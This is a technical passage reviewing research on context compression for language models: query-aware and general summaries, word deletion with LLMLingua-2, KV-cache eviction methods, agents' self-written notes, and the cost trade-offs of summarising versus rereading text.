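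Other tests confirm that a summary can help a lot when its writer knows the question. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), Qwen3.5-Flash answered 72.6% of questions correctly from documents averaging about 15,000 tokens. It answered 93.0% correctly when given only a 460-token summary that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for the question. Part of that gain could come from the stronger model working out the answer while summarising, but Qwen3.5-Flash still reached 85.9% with its own summaries, which were about twice as long.

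Query-aware summaries don't always have such an advantage. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, compared 14 ways of presenting Wikipedia pages to models answering short factual questions. They tested the original pages, selected passages, paraphrases, lists of facts and summaries, using 2,391 questions and four models. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the text still contained the answer. When it usually did, methods that used the question had no consistent advantage over methods that didn't.

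In that experiment, however, the general summaries were 28% or 44% as long as the original pages, depending on which model wrote them, while the question-specific ones were 1.7% or 3.4% as long. Knowing the question let the models write summaries 13 to 17 times shorter. Its questions also asked for single facts. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* tested questions whose evidence was spread through a long document, where a summary written for a known question can bring the relevant parts together.

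### What general summaries leave out

A general summary tends to favour the main points, so it answers some later questions more reliably than others. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a summary as "a prediction about the session's future needs". *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarisers discard exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. In its example, a summary says that the drug erlotinib is effective against several related enzymes, but drops the measurements of how strongly it acts on each. A reader could still learn what the drug does from that summary, but couldn't use it to choose between two of the drug's targets.

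A writer may omit the kind of detail it was asked to keep. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the writer was explicitly asked to include any constraints that should persist when summarising an agent's history. Codex still lost an average of 2.73 out of 3 rules each time it summarised, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. This difference suggests that a better writer can preserve much more, even without knowing the future questions.

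### Why deleting words worked better on MultiRC

LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words and never sees a question, was the best method for later MultiRC questions. For example, one sentence about Pushkin reads, "This angered the government, and led to his transfer from the capital (1820)." Keeping a quarter of its 13 words would leave about three, and "transfer capital 1820" would be enough to answer the question about that year. A method that deletes whole sentences must keep or delete all 13 words.

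Yao and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from deleting smaller units or from choosing them well. They used LLMLingua-2's scores to choose either words or whole sentences, and compared each with a random choice.

| Unit kept, at 25% of the tokens | Chosen at random | Chosen by LLMLingua-2's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| Single words | 70.9% | 80.7% |

Accuracy on later questions improved substantially only when the method selected single words instead of whole sentences and used good scores to choose them. Good scores help little when selecting whole sentences, because every sentence also includes less useful words. Selecting single words at random wastes space on words like "the" and "of".

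LLMLingua-2 and random sentence deletion both keep roughly 26% of the words in later questions' evidence. But LLMLingua-2 drops mostly function words, so it keeps 48% of the content words, compared with 26% for random deletion. This explains part of its lead over random deletion. When Yao and colleagues compared the methods at equal content-word retention, the lead fell from 12.5 points to 7.3. It fell to 4.9 points when they also accounted for how many words of each candidate answer survived.

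That last adjustment suggests a limit to the result. The reader only had to judge answers it was given, and a few matching words can help with that. Writing an answer from the same fragments may be harder. The advantage also depends on the reader's ability, and was only about 6 points for a small model with 2 billion parameters.

### Clinical trials and order numbers

The methods rank differently depending on the type of text. The next table shows each method's gain over random deletion on later questions, at a budget of about 25%.

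| Texts | Selecting for the known question | Deleting words with LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC paragraphs | −0.4 points | +12.1 points |
| Evidence Inference, reports of clinical trials | +12.4 points | +0.2 points |
| τ-bench, records of customer-service agents | +22.3 points | +4.0 points, not detectably above zero |

Every question in Evidence Inference asks whether one treatment differed significantly from another on some outcome. The reports average 112 sentences, and selecting sentences for one result tends to keep other results too. Even for later questions that shared no evidence sentence with the known one, selection kept 46% of the evidence, compared with 25% for random deletion. Accuracy on these questions rose by 9.8 points, although Yao and colleagues had predicted no benefit.

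Sentence selection kept slightly more of the text of these reports than LLMLingua-2, 28.9% of the tokens against 25.8%. When both methods kept about half the text, their results did not detectably differ.

In τ-bench, an agent calls software tools on behalf of a customer, and each question asks for an identifier that a later call will use, such as an order number. The reader answered correctly 85.9% of the time when the identifier was still in the record and 18.9% when it wasn't. Selecting for the next call preserved the identifier for 66% of later questions, compared with 52% for LLMLingua-2 and 42% for random deletion. Calls in the same task often need information from the same parts of the record, so selecting for the next call also helped preserve what later calls needed.

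Word deletion also works poorly on identifiers. A reader can reconstruct "his transfer from the capital" from two words, but can't reconstruct a missing digit. Even an intact order number may be useless if the words showing what the customer ordered are gone. That may be why LLMLingua-2 had no detectable gain in accuracy over random deletion, even though it kept more identifiers.

For sentence selection, accuracy across the three document collections rose by about 0.37 points for each additional percentage point of the later questions' evidence in the shortened text. Yao and colleagues fixed this estimate and then repeated the experiment with different known questions. Its predictions were off by 3.4 points on average. A query-aware summary can therefore be useful for later questions that draw on the same evidence, or on similar evidence nearby. There is little reason to expect any benefit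 for a collection of unrelated questions.

### Right answers without the evidence

The third collection, FEVER, consists of Wikipedia articles and claims that are true or false. Compared with random deletion, selecting sentences for one claim improved accuracy on later claims by 17.8 points, and LLMLingua-2 improved it by 21.0 points. These figures can be misleading because a model may give the right answer even when the shortened text no longer supports it.

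If the compressor has deleted the evidence for a true claim, a careful reader would say that the text doesn't support it, and the usual scoring would mark this answer wrong. A reader that guesses correctly, or remembers the fact from its training, would get the point. For false claims, the scoring instead rewards the answer "not supported", whether or not the evidence survived. When Yao and colleagues removed all the evidence for each later claim, the reader still got 98% of false claims right, but only 21% of true ones.

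They therefore ran another test on FEVER with three possible answers: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Selection scored 25.2 points higher than random deletion against the original labels. They then scored the answers against the remaining text, so that "not enough information" was correct if all the evidence had been removed. Selection's advantage disappeared, and it scored 83.3% to random deletion's 84.3%.

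Selection still kept more than twice as much of the later claims' evidence as random deletion, so its text supported more answers. The second score measures whether the reader's answers match the text it has, and selection did not improve it. When all the marked evidence for a claim was missing, the reader of the selected text reported this about 75% of the time. In the other cases it gave a verdict anyway, although the text may still have contained evidence that the annotators overlooked.

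LLMLingua-2's result on FEVER is harder to interpret. Its gain came entirely from true claims. Even when at most a fifth of a true claim's evidence words remained, the reader labeled the claim supported 56% of the time, about twice as often as after random sentence deletion. The remaining words may sometimes have been enough to support the claim, but the reader may also have accepted claims because their subject was familiar. Yao and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, because LLMLingua-2 leaves scattered pieces of almost every claim's evidence.

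Multiple-choice questions can mislead in a similar way. In their test of long conversations, gpt-6-luna chose the right answer out of four 81.4% of the time without any record of the conversation, because it could often rule out the other options. With the whole conversation, it scored 96.8%. A summary that scored 85% would therefore have contributed very little.

### Compressors that barely use the question

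Some compressors receive the question but produce nearly the same numerical memories whatever it is. *Beyond Compressing Everything* showed this for SeleCom. In a retrieval test, the researchers hid a seven-digit number among five documents and asked for it after compressing the text 32-fold. SeleCom and RAM, another query-aware method, never recovered the number, while PISCO, which compresses text without the question, recovered it 57.8% of the time.

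The researchers' own system, CoMem, changes the training to make the compressor use the question. Each training batch contains one document with eight different questions. Part of the training objective rewards the compressor for keeping each memory close to its representation of the document and making the eight memories different from one another. If a batch contained only different documents, the compressor could distinguish the memories by subject, and training would put less pressure on it to use the questions. CoMem recovered the hidden number 61.2% of the time.

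One experiment replaced CoMem's question with a general instruction to preserve everything useful. Accuracy fell by between 9 and 18 points on four sets of questions, including a drop from 70.1% to 56.0% on Natural Questions. These drops probably overstate the value of knowing the question, because CoMem had been trained to compress text for specific questions, not to follow a general instruction.

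The difference is smaller in a comparison with PISCO, a compressor designed to work without the question. With the same answering model and the same 32-fold compression, CoMem was 3 to 7 points more accurate on three of the four sets and about 1 point less accurate on the fourth.

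## Can a summary be prepared for questions nobody has asked yet?

A compressor that has to finish before the question arrives needs another way to choose what to keep. It can keep what a model needs to reproduce the text, what a model needs to answer invented questions, what a statistical estimate suggests future questions will require, or what is unusual in the text. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on KV caches, because a company that stores a document's cache can reuse it for every later request about that document.

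### How deleting cache entries summarises a text

When a language model reads a text, it stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token. It does this in each of its layers, and several times per layer in parallel units called heads. To process a later token, such as a word in a question, each head computes a query vector q and mixes the stored values v according to how well their keys k match q:

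output = Σ exp(q·kᵢ)·vᵢ / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

The model never rereads the text, so it must answer later questions using only these stored entries. Deleting 95% of them leaves the other 5% as a summary. Most methods give each entry a score and delete the lowest-scoring ones, and they differ mainly in where the score comes from.

Such a summary has few entries but still takes up many bits. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-4B stores 73,728 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, a cache cut to 5% still has about 59,000 bits for every token of the text, although 18 bits are enough to record which token it was. The lower bounds on summary size therefore can't explain why models get worse with a 5% cache. They get worse because a model can use cache entries only in the way it learned to, so it can't use information encoded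 in them some other way.

Caches also suit chunk-by-chunk reading, because the compressed caches of several chunks can be placed side by side. Zweiger and colleagues had the model either read the whole text and then compress each chunk's entries separately, or read each chunk in isolation before compressing it. Reading the whole text first preserved the model's behaviour better, even when the chunks had unrelated contents. Most of the cache results below come from models that had read everything before compressing, so a model that reads chunk by chunk might do worse.

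### What seeing the question is worth

SnapKV, a widely used method, scores each entry by the attention it receives from the last 64 tokens of the input. In most published tests the question comes at the end, so those 64 tokens contain it and SnapKV keeps whatever the question attends to. If a company compresses a document before anyone has asked about it, the last 64 tokens are the end of the document, so SnapKV keeps whatever that passage attends to.

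Luo and colleagues measured how much hiding the question affects six methods. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and RULER, a set of artificial tests in which a model must find planted facts, count words or trace connections in a long text. Each method deleted 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the entries, once with the question visible and once with it hidden. They also tested three trivial rules: delete at random, keep the entries with the shortest keys, or keep the start and end of the text. The experiment produced 144,300 answers.

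The next table compares each method with the trivial rule that did best in the same conditions, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right.

| Method | What the score depends on | Lead, question hidden | Lead, question visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 | +0.132 | 0.198 |
| AdaKV | the same, with the budget divided unevenly among heads | −0.018 | +0.154 | 0.172 |
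| TOVA | attention from the last token | +0.095 | +0.198 | 0.103 |
| Expected Attention | estimated attention from future text | −0.051 | −0.027 | 0.024 |
| H2O | attention from all tokens | −0.133 | −0.112 | 0.021 |
| KeyDiff | how unusual the key is | +0.171 | +0.183 | 0.011 |

With the question hidden, SnapKV did worse than the best trivial rule. The comparison covered 36 combinations of model, task group and deletion rate, and in 27 of them the best trivial rule was to keep the start and the end. Only KeyDiff beat the best trivial rule consistently, in 31 of the 36 combinations. TOVA also beat it on average, but in only 21 combinations.

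Methods whose scores depend more on the question gained more from seeing it. Luo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since six methods in the expected order are weak evidence for a general law. They also withdrew their ranking of H2O because it needs a different implementation of attention from the other methods. In a separate check, switching implementations lowered scores by 0.221, which is more than H2O's deficit. Their RULER texts were nominally 8,192 tokens long, and two of the three models share an ancestry. They did not test KVzip, the best-known method designed for hidden questions, because it has to process the text more than once.

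### Keeping what is unusual

KeyDiff averages the keys of the whole text and keeps the entries whose keys point furthest from that average. Repetitive text produces similar keys, so an odd sentence stands out. In one retrieval test, Luo and colleagues deleted 90% of the cache. KeyDiff scored 0.663 out of a possible 0.993, compared with 0.077 for SnapKV and 0.100 for keeping the start and end.

RULER makes this easy because its planted facts often sit in repetitive filler. Luo and colleagues predicted that KeyDiff's lead would shrink on LongBench, a collection of more natural texts, and it did. KeyDiff still beat the trivial rules on two of the three models, by 0.019 to 0.088, but other methods sometimes scored higher than KeyDiff.

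With less space, KeyDiff can fall behind even the trivial rules. Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, kept 5% of the cache on LongBench's natural texts with the model Qwen3-8B. KeyDiff scored 19.1 out of 100, while keeping the start and end scored 28.1. In ordinary prose, the unusual parts may be rare words or odd phrases that nobody will ask about. In the log of accounts, the identifiers are all about equally unusual, so KeyDiff would give a reader no reason to keep one over another.

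### Estimating the future questions

Expected Attention replaces the missing question with a probability distribution. It looks at the query vectors that the model produced while reading the text and assumes that future ones will follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same mean μ and covariance Σ. The average weight that a key k would receive from such vectors then has an exact formula:

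average of exp(q·k) = exp(μ·k + ½·kᵀΣk)

The method can therefore score every entry without generating any questions. But a model may produce quite different query vectors when it reads a document than when it answers a question about it. Averaging over many vectors also favours entries that are moderately useful all the time over an entry that is essential once.

In *VarRate*, Esmat, Shah and Jannesari (2026) tested Expected Attention on three LongBench tasks, keeping 20% of the cache. Hiding the question lowered its score by 21.68 points, more than for any other method they report. SnapKV lost 13.0 points on one model and 14.7 on another. The researchers explain that Expected Attention's estimate comes from the model's reading of its input, which ordinarily includes the question. They also reproduced Expected Attention's published results with the question visible and half the cache kept,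 so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the drop.

In Luo and colleagues' RULER tests, Expected Attention scored below the trivial rules even when the question was visible, so it had little advantage to lose. This may explain why the 0.024 in their table differs so much from the 21.68 points.

Esmat and colleagues' method, VarRate, uses SnapKV's unreliable scores but makes their errors less harmful. It deletes no tokens, and it approximates most entries as a sum of standard patterns, using at least 16 patterns and more for tokens with higher scores. If a token's score is too low, the model still has a rough approximation of it. VarRate lost only 3.5 and 5.5 points on the two models when the question was hidden.

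Blurring also has limits. With 10% of the cache, VarRate's score on one model dropped to 29.9, below KVzip's 42.1. By default, VarRate stores every sixteenth token exactly, and those copies took up about two thirds of the space. Storing fewer exact copies raised the score to 48.9, but with 20% of the cache, the same change lowered scores on some other tasks.

### Keeping enough to reproduce the text

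If a model could reproduce the whole text from its compressed cache, it could answer any question that it could have answered from the text. *KVzip* (2025) builds on this idea by having the model read the text twice. The second time, the text follows an instruction to repeat it, and the model processes both with the full cache available. *KVzip* scores each cache entry by the strongest attention it receives during this second reading.

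The method works well when there is plenty of space. *KVzip* reports that it can delete up to 70% of the cache with negligible loss. In Esmat and colleagues' test with 20% of the cache and the question hidden, it stayed within 5 points of the full cache on both models. However, the second reading adds a lot of overhead. *EchoPress* (2026) measured this overhead at 2.1 to 2.2 times the first reading, and Esmat and colleagues measured it at 3.7 times. VarRate's overhead was 0.44 times.

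The method stops working well at smaller budgets. Shi tested KVzip+, a version that also accounts for how much each entry contributes to the model's output, on RULER texts of about 4,000 tokens. With the full cache, the model scored 96.5.

| Share of the cache kept | KVzip+ (rereads everything) | KV² (rereads unusual tokens) | Attic-KV (rereads unusual tokens and invented questions with answers) |
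|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.0 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| 5% | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| 3% | 31.5 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

Shi traced the failure to what the model rereads when repeating the text. In seven of eight tests with planted facts, KVzip+ kept only 5.7–7.1% of the answer's entries at a 5% budget, hardly more than random deletion. Repeating natural prose requires attention to nearly every word, so the method spreads its budget over the whole text. In the eighth test, the filler was one repeated sentence, which a model can continue without looking back, and the method kept 50.1% of the answer's entries.

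*KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) concentrates the budget by having the model reread only selected tokens. In Shi's tests, the method selected them using KeyDiff's measure of unusualness. KeyDiff on its own scored only 23.4 at the 5% budget, so a token's unusualness seems to be a better guide to whether the model should reread it than to whether the model should keep it.

A further experiment shows that a question may be a poor guide to what to keep in the cache unless its answer is included. Shi used a simpler scoring rule and varied only what the model processed before 95% of the cache was deleted.

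| What the model processed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The whole text again | 37.8 |
| The question alone | 47.0 |
| The question and its right answer | 93.5 |
| (Nothing deleted) | 94.7 |

Suppose a text names Paula as Mary's boss, and the question is who Mary's boss is. The model attends to "Mary" while it reads the question, and to "Paula" only when it produces the answer. A compressor that relies on attention measured while the model reads the question may therefore keep Mary's name and delete Paula's.

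The score of 93.5 came from preparing a separate cache for each question, so it doesn't show that one 5% cache could serve them all. Shi also had the model reread every planted fact that a question might ask about, and nothing else. On texts with few such facts, a single cache then scored 98.5 or more. This method requires knowing in advance which sentences matter, but the result shows that one small cache can hold several answers.

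Some methods improve on deletion by writing new entries. *RestoreKV* (2026) trains a few extra tokens that attend to the full cache before deletion and add entries of their own, within the same total budget. At 5% of the cache, this raised KVzip's score with Qwen3-4B from 38.2 to 73.2.

### Preparing for invented questions

In Cartridges, a 2025 system by Eyuboglu and colleagues, the model holds conversations with itself about a document, which they call self-study. The system then trains a small cache on these conversations until the model responds much as it would with the full text. According to Shi, they found that a cache trained on the document alone memorised the wording but helped little with other tasks, whereas self-study carried over to new questions.

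This is slow. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, put the cost at about 30 minutes on eight H100s, powerful AI chips, for each collection of text. Zweiger and colleagues replace the training with a direct calculation:

1. Collect query vectors from the model as it repeats the text and answers a few prompts about it.
2. Choose a small subset of the original keys.
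3. Give each chosen key a weight, so that together they attract about as much attention from those vectors as all the original keys did.
4. Compute new values by least squares, so that the attention outputs for those vectors come as close as possible to the originals.

A version of this method scored 0.416 on questions about scientific papers, using Qwen3-4B and 5% of the cache. The full cache scored 0.444, KVzip 0.220, a written summary 0.219 and no text 0.104. On highly detailed patient records, written summaries did no better than giving the model no records.

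The invented conversations contributed little to this result and were among the least important parts of the method. Zweiger and colleagues found that this self-study produced slightly better query vectors than repeating the text, but it took 139 seconds instead of 8 on a 60,000-token text. Even a version that used only repetition beat KVzip on RULER. Repeating the text can therefore work at small budgets if the method also recomputes the entries it keeps. This qualifies Shi's conclusion that KVzip fails because it rereads everything.

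Shi's own method, Attic-KV, has the model write six questions a reader is likely to ask and answer them with quotations from the text. Adding these questions and answers to KV² raised its RULER scores by 0.4 to 5.2 points, with the largest gain at the 3% budget. Adding them to KVzip+ raised its scores by 2.2 to 7.2 points. Most of the improvement came from rereading less, since replacing the full rereading with unusual tokens, while keeping the same invented questions, added a further 8.8 to 38.0 points.

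People's real questions about long documents are harder to prepare for than questions about planted facts. Shi compressed the cache of each of 105 documents once, to 5% of its size, and then asked all 1,951 questions that came with the documents. Answers from the full cache scored 65.7 on a measure of how closely their wording matched the reference answers. With compression, Attic-KV scored highest at 36.2, little more than half the full-cache score, followed by KV² at 34.3 and KVzip+ at 28.1.

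### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent on a long task has to guess repeatedly which facts it will need later. After each step it may rewrite its notes and discard what it has just seen, so a fact must stay in the notes through every rewrite until the agent needs it. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, measure the damage by comparing three versions of the agent's memory: its full history, the notes it actually wrote, and notes of the same size written in hindsight. For the hindsight notes, a model writes eight condensed versions of the full history, and the researchers pick the one from which the agent is most likely to choose the right next action.

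- Budget loss: loss(hindsight notes) − loss(full history).
- Write-time regret: loss(actual notes) − loss(hindsight notes).

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the right action. Write-time regret resembles the gap between a query-oblivious summary and a query-aware one of the same size. It also includes the damage from repeated rewriting, which the hindsight notes avoid because they are written from the full history in one step.

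Shen and Li used text-based cooking games. A scripted explorer visited every room and read a recipe, then wandered for up to 40 more steps. A small language model then had to find the ingredients and cook the meal. With the full history, the small model won 97.8% of the games, and with about 47 tokens of the right facts it won at least as many. With 128 tokens of notes that a model had written along the way, it never won more than 11%. The budget loss was close to zero, so the notes had enough room but contained the wrong facts.

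Regret grew with the number of rewrites. When the fact that mattered was one to four steps old, regret averaged 0.61, meaning the agent gave the right action a bit over half the probability it would have given with the hindsight notes. When the fact was ten or more steps old, regret was between 1.87 and 2.30, meaning the agent gave the right action roughly a sixth to a tenth of the probability it would have given with those notes. Most of the rise came within the first ten rewrites.

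These figures are weaker evidence of how well the writer guesses what will be needed than they seem. The writer had read the recipe before the wandering began, so the experiment largely tested whether it would keep copying a fact it had reason to think important. In an earlier version, the wandering came before the recipe and did not increase regret, because the explorer kept passing the ingredients and seeing them again.

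Telling the writer which kinds of fact to keep helped more than training did. With 256 tokens and a plain instruction to summarise, the agent won 20.0% of games without wandering and 2.2% after 40 steps of wandering. A rule to always keep the map and the locations of food, tools and appliances raised these rates to 40.0% and 22.2%. The rule contains some information about the kind of questions to expect, and the writer can apply it at every rewrite.

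Shen and Li also trained a writer to prefer notes that had led to better decisions. In the 128-token tests, this raised wins from 3.3% to 10.4% when there was no wandering, but there was no clear gain after long delays. One reason is that the training examples often included no useful note to prefer. In about half of those taken after the recipe appeared, none of the six candidate notes contained any of its instructions, because an earlier rewrite had dropped them.

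A note's usefulness when first written also barely predicted how the game would end, with a correlation of at most 0.07. Its usefulness after further rewriting predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of 0.48. The same could happen in a tree of summaries, where an excellent chunk summary is of little use if the next level drops the details that made it valuable.

When an agent can look things up, its answers may not reveal such losses. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) found that one compression method preserved the accuracy of an agent's answers. But across the methods tested, the share of searches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 11.7% to as much as 21.3%.

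### Choosing for several possible next steps

A writer that knows the current question can still reserve some space for later ones. Yao and colleagues tried this on their records of customer-service agents, where each question asks for an identifier that a software call will need. A language model read the record so far and wrote ten questions that might come later. A selector then chose pieces of the record to maximise

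F(S) = Σ w(q)·[1 − Π (1 − p(u, q))]

Here S is the set of pieces kept, the sum is over the questions q, and the product is over the pieces u in S. The number p(u, q) is a model's estimate of the probability that answering question q requires piece u. The current question has a weight w of 0.5 and each invented question 0.05, so the ten invented questions together count as much as the current one. The product discourages duplication, because if S already contains a piece with p = 0.8 for a question, adding a second such piece raises the term in brackets only from 0.80 to 0.96.

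This raised accuracy on later calls by 12.8 points and lowered it on the current call by 10.6, compared with selecting for the current question alone. About half of the gain on later calls came from the answering model declining fewer questions. Among the questions it did answer, the gain was 5.8 points and could have been due to chance. A simpler selector, which kept anything needed to answer at least one of the ten invented questions, raised accuracy by 8.7 points on later calls and lowered it by 12.0 on the current one.

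No selector that Yao and colleagues tested was more accurate than selection for the current question on both the current call and later ones. Whether it is worth giving up accuracy on the current call to gain it on later ones depends on how many later calls there are and how bad an error on the current one would be. For example, better accuracy on the next two calls may not make up for an agent cancelling the wrong order now.

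### When the guesses miss

Shi's experiments also show that a cache prepared in advance can work very well for questions about facts the preparation covered and still be almost useless for questions about facts it missed. A model first copied out every sentence that it identified as stating a specific fact, then reread only that list before deleting 95% of the cache. In tests where the list included 96–97% of the planted facts, the score was 94.7 to 96.5. Where it included 76%, the score was 76.2. In two tests it included only 14–15%, and the scores were 0.0 and 6.5.

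The texts in those last two tests were long lists of similar statements, each pairing a name with a value. A model can't tell which line will matter, because somebody might ask about any of them. In the accounts log, an extreme case, a model that prepares for questions about six different accounts has covered 0.6% of a chunk, and questions about the other 994 accounts are no less likely.

Yao and colleagues' results for written summaries give a rough estimate of how often a writer must guess the question correctly for a summary aimed at that question to beat a general one. With qwen3.8-flash as the writer, a paragraph summary written for the right question scores 13.1 points higher than a general summary, and one written for the wrong question scores 10.7 points lower. Guessing is therefore better on average if more than 45% of guesses are right. With gpt-6.1-sol, the threshold is 50%. This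 estimate assumes that a wrongly guessed question does as much harm as the wrong questions in their experiment, which were real questions about the same paragraph.

Most writers couldn't name the next question with that much confidence, but they can often predict what sort of question it will be, which is why the rule about food and tools helped in the cooking games. In Lin, Snell and colleagues' work on sleep-time compute, a model works through a text before any question arrives. They found that this preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict from the text. A question prompted by an unexpected event is likely to be among the hardest to predict.

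## When is it better to keep the text and read it again?

The lower bounds on summary size apply only when the combiner has only the summaries. A system that also keeps the text can read it again when a summary lacks the information needed to answer a question. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since the whole accounts log takes up only 320 kilobytes. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often store the full transcript of a session, even though they continue from the summary alone. The main constraint is the compute a model needs to read the text again, so the choice depends largely on how many questions people will ask.

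### When a summary pays for itself

Suppose building a reusable summary costs B, answering a question from the full text costs t, and answering it from the summary costs s. For n questions the totals are n·t and B + n·s, so the summary is cheaper when

n > B / (t − s)

Tirmazi and colleagues give the prices of Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, summarizing a 100,000-token text in 10,000 tokens costs $1.00 for reading and $0.50 for writing. Each question then costs $0.10 if the model reads the summary, instead of $1.00 if it rereads the text. The break-even point is 1.50/0.90, or about 1.7 questions, so the summary is cheaper from the second question on. Ten questions cost $2.50 with the summary and $10 without it.

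Tirmazi and colleagues' figure of $13 and 26 minutes per question is much higher because their agent summarises its 800,000-token history afresh for every question, so it never recovers the cost of writing the summary. If the history fits into the model's context window, the agent could answer from it directly for $8 and skip the 26 minutes. A single reusable summary of 100,000 tokens would also cost $13 to build but would save $7 per question, so it too would pay for itself by the second question.

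Prompt caching, the discount that many providers give on recently processed text, can change this a good deal. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the first question about the 100,000-token text still costs $1.00, but each later one costs $0.10. The summary then becomes cheaper at the eighth question instead of the second. The discount lasts only as long as the provider keeps the processed text, so it helps more with a burst of questions than with one question a month. It also doesn't reduce the cost of writing, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out.

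Answers from the summary are often worse than answers from the full text, which the formula doesn't account for. On MultiRC, general summaries led to 9 to 12 fewer right answers per hundred than the full paragraphs. If the loss were 10 per hundred in the example above, using the summary would save 90 cents per question but raise the chance of a wrong answer by 10 percentage points. The summary would then be worth using only if a wrong answer costs less than $9.

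### Break-even points on four sets of questions

Yao and colleagues calculated the break-even point for selecting about a quarter of a text's sentences for one known question. The table counts the tokens the model reads, assuming no caching and a separate request for each later question.

| Texts | Tokens to select sentences | Tokens per question, full text | Tokens per question, shortened text | Break-even (later questions) | Average number of later questions |
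|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 22,181 | 4,889 | 1,535 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| FEVER | 2,795 | 671 | 311 | 7.8 | 27.2 |
| LoCoMo (long conversations) | 180,510 | 22,721 | 6,270 | 11.0 | 149.6 |
| MultiRC | 2,605 | 1,446 | 1,259 | 14.0 | 10.2 |

These figures are higher than in the worked example mainly because the selection is expensive. The model answers a separate question about every sentence, and on the first three sets this takes between four and eight times as many tokens as answering one question from the full text. The saving per question is also smaller, because the method keeps a quarter of the text instead of a tenth, and the instructions and the question take up the same space whatever happens to the text. MultiRC paragraphs are so short that shortening them saves only 13% of each request. (The MultiRC figure is also the least certain, since Yao and colleagues extrapolated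 it from requests that asked many questions at once.)

Shortening a text is worthwhile only if enough questions are asked about it. The reports in Evidence Inference have too few, so shortening them costs 55% more than rereading the full report for each question. For the LoCoMo conversations, shortening costs 67% less than rereading. If all the questions about a text arrive together, the model can read the full text once and answer them in a single request. On all four datasets, this costs less than shortening the text.

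### Cheaper readers

The cost of reading also depends on which model does it. *Clarify, Then Focus* describes a small model that rewrites each customer-service call once as a list of short, self-contained statements, for about $265 per million calls. A second small model answers each question from the statements for about $7 per million calls. The projected total for 20 questions is $398 per million calls, compared with $38,319 if the larger Claude Haiku 4.5 reads such statements 20 times.

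Only part of that saving comes from reuse. If the small models had to rewrite the calls for every question, 20 questions would cost about $5,430, still a seventh of the price of Haiku. The statements are easier for a small model to understand than the call, though they aren't meant to be shorter. But the model needs training on each new question, which the projection leaves out. A general-purpose small reader without such training did much worse.

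A small model can also select which text to keep after the question arrives. In *EnComp*, Do, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 395 million parameters to estimate how much harder the question would be to answer if a given sentence were removed from a passage. It kept 12–20% of the text in 20 passages found by a search, and took about 0.045 seconds. When Llama-3.3-70B read the shortened text, its share of exactly right answers was within two percentage points of its share with the full passages on all five sets of questions. The researchers still prefer compressing in advance when the collection is fixed and engineers can adapt the reader to the compressed form. They recommend waiting for the question when people need to inspect the source text or can't change the reader.

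### Notes with page numbers

Many systems combine a reusable summary with the original text. An early example is ReadAgent, which Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, built from instructions to an ordinary language model:

1. The model divides the text into pages, choosing natural places to pause.
2. It shortens each page to a "gist" and labels the gist with the page number.
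3. When a question arrives, the model reads all the gists and names the pages it wants to see again.
4. The chosen pages replace their gists, and the model answers from the mixture.

On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about articles of around 4,000 words, Google's PaLM 2 reached 77.5% accuracy using the gists alone. Accuracy rose to 86.9% when the model could look up as many as six pages, although it looked up only 2.5 on average. With the full article, accuracy was 85.8%. PaLM 2 handled long inputs less well than current models do, so the small lead over the full text may not hold for newer models.

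The quality of the gists matters less when the model can look up the original text. When Lee and colleagues tripled the maximum page size, the model shortened the text more, and accuracy fell by 5 points with the gists alone but by only about 1 point with look-up.

With up to two pages looked up per question, ReadAgent read only 20% fewer words than a model that read the whole article for each of the article's roughly nine questions. Preparing the gists takes more than one pass through the article. Judging by the reported word counts, ReadAgent's total falls to that of the other model at about the sixth question.

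### Summaries prepared in advance or on request

Looking up a page or two works poorly for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Microsoft's GraphRAG, the system in *From Local to Global* (2024), summarizes the collection before any question is asked. A language model extracts the entities mentioned in each chunk, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them. Software groups closely connected entities into communities, with small communities nested inside larger ones, and the model summarizes each community. To answer a question, the model reads the community summaries in batches, drafts an answer from each batch, and combines the drafts.

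Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG* describes a later system that doesn't use a language model until someone asks a question. Its index records only which noun phrases occur together. The model splits the question into three to five narrower ones, and the system ranks the chunks by their similarity to each. A model then checks the most promising chunks for relevance, up to a fixed number of checks. Finally, the model extracts the relevant claims and uses them to answer the question.

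In a test on 5,590 news articles, building this index cost 0.1% as much as building GraphRAG's. With 500 relevance checks, answering a question cost 4% as much as GraphRAG's search at its recommended level of detail, and the answers were better for questions about both the whole collection and specific facts. A reusable summary saves money only if using it costs less than searching the text. GraphRAG's summaries would never have saved money here, however many questions came, because GraphRAG reads every community summary at the chosen level for each question.

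The test has some weaknesses. Microsoft compared its own systems on 100 artificial questions, and a language model judged the answers on qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, not accuracy. The comparison also left out the summaries of the largest communities. *From Local to Global* recommends these summaries for collections that attract many broad questions because they take far fewer tokens to read. Microsoft still sees a use for summaries written in advance, because people can read them as reports and adding them to the newer method would probably improve its answers.

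### A summary with the record behind it

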